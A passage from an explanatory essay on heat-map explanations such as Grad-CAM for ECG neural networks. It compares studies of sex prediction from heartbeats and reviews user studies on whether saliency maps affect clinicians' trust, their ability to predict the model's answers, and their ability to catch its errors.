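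Neither physician could name a feature that the highlights consistently marked. Doctors read QRS complexes one at a time, so both expected the same mark on every beat, but the red areas usually didn't repeat. The physicians suspected that the network had learned to react to noise in poor recordings. They asked for the predicted probabilities and the make-up of the data, and their confidence in the network fell.

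They had reason to expect a repeating mark. A network may need only one good beat, just as it may need only one of the interchangeable segments in the LIME example. But Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, so beats that produce the same values in the feature maps get the same colour.

A likely reason the marks didn't repeat is that the maps were too coarse. The last convolutional layer had only five positions, each covering two seconds, so the researchers took their maps from the layer before it. If the downslope of an R wave lasts 40 milliseconds, a ten-second map needs 250 positions for each to be that short. With fewer positions, each one combines several parts of a beat, and successive beats line up with the positions differently. The network may also have used a feature that can't be found in any single beat, such as heart rate, which is higher in women on average.

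### Why most of the women's maps were dark

Storås and colleagues made 919 maps, all from recordings that the network had classified correctly. They describe 93.3 per cent of the women's maps as dark blue, the colour for low importance, compared with 60 per cent of the men's.

Removing negative values could produce this difference. The predicted values printed with the example maps suggest the network had a single output between 0 and 1, with one sex at each end. If a high output means "man" and the software explains that output for every patient, evidence for "woman" counts as negative.

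For example, suppose a feature map responds to a shape that is more common in women, with values 0, 2, 0, 1 and a weight of −1. The contributions are 0, −2, 0, −1, which correctly push the output towards "woman". Grad-CAM sets negative contributions to zero, so the user sees a dark map for a confident and correct answer. Reversing the sign before this step gives 0, 2, 0, 1, and the map highlights the second and fourth positions.

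The physicians suggested another explanation, that the network had learned patterns typical of men and answered "woman" when it found none. The feature maps for a woman would then be close to zero and a constant would decide the answer, as in the earlier example of a network that recognises a flat series by the absence of a bump. Reversing the sign for the women's recordings would help to tell the two explanations apart. If the maps stay dark, the physicians are probably right, but if they light up, the network had positive evidence for "woman" that the software discarded.

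Neither explanation accounts for why the maps of so many men are dark, but the choice of layer may. When Grad-CAM is applied to a layer before the last convolutional one, it no longer breaks the score down exactly, and an averaged gradient can have the wrong sign at the positions where a feature map is active. Evidence for "man" would then come out negative and also disappear from the map.

### What could explain the different results

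| | Hicks and colleagues | Storås and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One averaged beat, 1.2 seconds | Ten seconds |
| Layer used for the map | Last | Second to last |
| Accuracy on test data | 89% | 74% |
| Readers of the maps | The researchers | Two physicians, unaware of the patient's sex |
| Tests beyond the map | Blanked waves, logistic regression | None |

The length of the input probably matters most. Averaged beats contain less noise and, as in Brody and colleagues' work on the left atrium, line up across patients, so a reader can compare maps at a glance. Storås and colleagues suggest averaged beats as a remedy. Networks still seem to find the waves in longer inputs. When Hicks and colleagues trained networks to measure the QT interval, the average error was 3.1 milliseconds with averaged beats and 3.6 with ten-second recordings. But the map gets worse with longer inputs, because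 its few positions have to cover many beats.

Storås and colleagues blame the highlighting method, not the network, for the physicians' poor impression of the heat maps. They point out that other networks have exceeded 84 per cent accuracy on the same data, so the recordings must be good enough. But those results also mean that their own network missed signals that others found. A weaker network may rely on less consistent features, and a map that showed those features accurately would look inconsistent too.

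The readers also had different tasks. Hicks and colleagues interpreted their own maps, eight of which they show, whereas the physicians had to find a pattern without knowing the answer. Two physicians are too few to estimate how many doctors would agree, and cardiologists might have recognised more. Giving both sets of maps to the same physicians would show how much depends on the reader.

Even with averaged beats and an accurate network, a map can be poor. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) trained 90 networks on averaged beats, ten for each of nine diagnoses, with different random starting weights. The networks' mean AUROC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. Of the 12 highlighting methods compared, Grad-CAM showed the most variation in how well maps from networks trained for the same diagnosis agreed. Altering the 30 per cent of the data that Grad-CAM ranked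 highest lowered the AUROC only to 0.92, whereas doing the same for SmoothGrad lowered it to about 0.50.

Coarseness may again explain part of this result, because their 22-layer network halves the length of the beat every two layers, which would leave almost no positions at the end. Still, the result makes it important to know whether Hicks and colleagues' downslope appears in more than one network. They trained five networks on different parts of their data and could check this by comparing the maps.

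Storås, Mæland and colleagues (2025) returned to intervals and wave heights, for which doctors know which part of the beat matters, in *Evaluating gradient based explanation methods for neural network ECG analysis using heatmaps*. Medical experts judged nine methods, including Grad-CAM, and the researchers also tested each one by altering the recordings. Some methods were clearly inferior, but none was consistently the best.

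### Liking a map

The physicians disliked the maps and lost trust in the network, but nobody asked them to predict its answers or find its mistakes. Liking a map, trusting the model, predicting its answers and catching its errors are separate outcomes, and most user studies measure only one or two of them.

In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) measured which explanations people preferred. They showed 455 people recruited online pairs of explanations for a network's answer and asked which was better. The inputs were photographs, short texts, sound recordings and heartbeats. For heartbeats, three of the four explanations highlighted parts of the beat, and the fourth showed the training beats that produced the most similar values in the network's last convolutional layer.

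Participants chose the similar beats in 84.8 per cent of the comparisons that included them. They chose Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM) in 42.0 per cent of its comparisons, plain gradients in 40.4 per cent and SHAP in 32.8 per cent. These three figures for highlights are lower because they include comparisons with the similar beats. If Grad-CAM++ lost to the similar beats as often as the other two methods did, it won about 55 per cent of its comparisons with those two. The researchers left LIME out of the heartbeat test because adapting it was not straightforward.

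The highlights sometimes fell on flat stretches of the heartbeat instead of the spikes, and the researchers give this as a reason people liked them less. But the network may have used those flat stretches, so people's choices measure how plausible an explanation looks. A similar beat with the same label looks convincing even if the network relied on a detail nobody would notice in either beat.

Whether doctors prefer highlights depends on the alternative. In *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia detection from electrocardiograms* (2025), medical professionals preferred highlights to counterfactual recordings with a different label, and found that highlights fitted better with the way they read electrocardiograms. In *Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial infarction identification* (2024), by Riek, Gokhale and colleagues, clinicians judged highlights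 for identifying heart attacks caused by a blocked artery. Arends and colleagues report that the average rating for helpfulness in that study was only 0.66 on a scale from −3 to +3.

LIME has had a more favorable reception on electrocardiograms, but from researchers who used it. In a 2021 *JAMA Cardiology* study, Hughes, Tison and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) applied it to a network that matched cardiologists on many diagnoses. According to UCSF's *Explainable AI for ECGs*, LIME highlighted "physiologically-relevant" segments. This makes the highlights plausible, but doesn't show whether seeing them would improve a doctor's decisions.

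### Trusting the model

Highlights can raise trust even when they contain no information. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether reviews were deceptive. Highlighting words increased participants' trust in a program's predictions, even when the words were chosen at random.

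This makes surveys of trust hard to interpret without a control. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* reports that 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that written reports based on SHAP scores increased their trust in a heartbeat classifier. The reports covered selected, representative beats. To learn whether the cardiologists were responding to the scores, a study would also have to show them equally fluent reports based on random scores.

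Clinicians who say that a heat map increases their trust may still not act on it. The review *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* finds that clinicians mostly treat such maps as reassurance after the fact, and that the maps rarely change how they manage a patient.

### Predicting the model's answers

If people understand how a model decides, they should be able to predict its answers. Alqaraawi and colleagues tested people's understanding this way, using photographs and 64 participants. Each person saw 12 example pictures with the network's results, then predicted whether it would recognise a cat or horse in a new picture. Half of them also saw highlights on the examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation. Those who saw the highlights predicted 60.7 per cent of the answers correctly, and the others 55.1 per cent. The highlights drew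 their attention to parts such as legs and tails, and they mentioned general properties such as background and colour less often.

The most direct evidence on highlighted series comes from *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers made artificial series of 200 steps by adding a 30-step peak (class A) or valley (class B) to a random, wandering line. They simulated the "AI" without a network, had it always give the right class, and drew the highlights themselves so they could shift them sideways by an exact amount.

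Two hundred participants each practised on 20 series with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for another 20 without feedback. The highlight showed where the peak or valley was but not which of the two it was, so participants also had to look at the curve. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Overlap of highlight and pattern | Answers predicted correctly | Participants who named the right pattern | Participants who described only the colours |
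|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 | 6 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 | 1 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 7 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 9 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70 per cent overlap than at 100 per cent, but the difference between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive. Real maps can easily be misaligned by this much. A highlight from the standard FCN can lie seven steps from the pattern responsible, which would reduce its overlap with a 30-step pattern to 77 per cent.

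With perfect highlights, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80 per cent of the answers while many others stayed near chance, a difference the averages don't show. Only 12 of those 23 could name the right pattern afterwards. The task was hard even with a perfect map, because a line that moves by about 0.15 per step typically wanders by 0.15 × √30 ≈ 0.8 over 30 steps, nearly the height of the peak. Doctors reading a heartbeat have the advantage of knowing its waves, but real networks rarely follow a rule this simple.

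People were poor judges of their own understanding. With perfect highlights, 59 per cent of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70 and 55 per cent overlap, 40 and 37 per cent still agreed, although predictions were close to guessing. Ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the highlights were perfect, but otherwise most of the correlations were close to zero. A questionnaire would therefore have missed much of the harm from the shifted highlights. Every group saw some highlight, so the experiment can't show whether a badly placed one is worse than none.

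### Catching its errors

The simulated AI in Baer and colleagues' study never made a mistake, so participants had no errors to catch. In Alqaraawi and colleagues' study, participants were worst at predicting the network's output when it was wrong. Even with highlights, they predicted 49.2 per cent of its false alarms and 43.8 per cent of its misses. They tended to assume that the network would be right, and the highlights didn't correct this. When the network missed a horse, the heat map usually showed very little, because it can't mark missing evidence. The researchers caution that they did not design the study to compare types of error.

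Experts may not do much better. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed with 82.5 per cent accuracy alone, 87.7 per cent with an AI's answer, and 88.5 per cent with both the answer and a SmoothGrad map. Most of the improvement came from the answer, and 31 per cent of the changes surgeons made because of the map were for the worse.

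Some users may not look closely at the explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), 87 per cent of the participants who were shown an attention test hidden in the explanations failed it. The researchers admit that they hid it too well, but also conclude that most people did not read every explanation in detail.

Heat maps have been more useful to developers who already know which answers are wrong. *Beyond black-box electrocardiogram analysis* (Pantelidis, Mystakidi and colleagues, 2026) applied Grad-CAM to errors made by a network that classifies fast heart rhythms. The highlights suggested that the network had treated noise as extra P waves and so reported atrial flutter where there was none. Such a finding can guide retraining. A doctor on a ward has a harder task because they don't know in advance which answers are wrong.

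### When trust in a weak model falls

Lower trust can be a good result. In the husky-and-wolf experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues wanted people to trust the classifier less after seeing that it relied on snow, and people did trust it less. Storås and colleagues' network was wrong about one recording in four, so if the physicians had expected a reliable system, losing confidence made their view of it more accurate.

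But the snow highlight showed a specific fault, whereas the physicians lost confidence because they saw no repeating mark, which a coarse layer could cause even in an excellent network. Their doubts may have been justified for the network as a whole, but all the maps came from correct answers, and the 15 that they inspected most closely came from the most certain ones.

A doctor needs heat maps that lower trust in the wrong answers. Suppose a network gives 100 answers, of which 74 are right. If the maps make a doctor reject half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, 37 of the remaining 50 are right, which is still 74 per cent. If the doctor instead rejects 20 of the 26 wrong answers and 10 of the right ones, 64 of the remaining 70 are right, or 91 per cent. Average trust falls in both cases, but the maps help only in the second.

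A study could test whether heat maps help doctors spot a network's mistakes by giving them right and wrong answers from a strong and a weak network. Some doctors would see no map, some the real map, and some a map from another patient. Predicting the patient's sex is a convenient task because the correct answer is known and doctors can't work it out from the trace, though for a diagnosis they could also draw on their own reading. The real maps would be useful if they led doctors to reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

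A heat map may be the wrong tool for deciding how far to trust a network overall. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* reports interviews with 23 clinicians in England, who valued explanations of electrocardiogram software but did not consider them essential if the software was accurate. The physicians in Storås and colleagues' study had asked for the predicted probabilities. Those probabilities, together with the 74 per cent test accuracy, would have given them a better reason for caution than the missing marks did.
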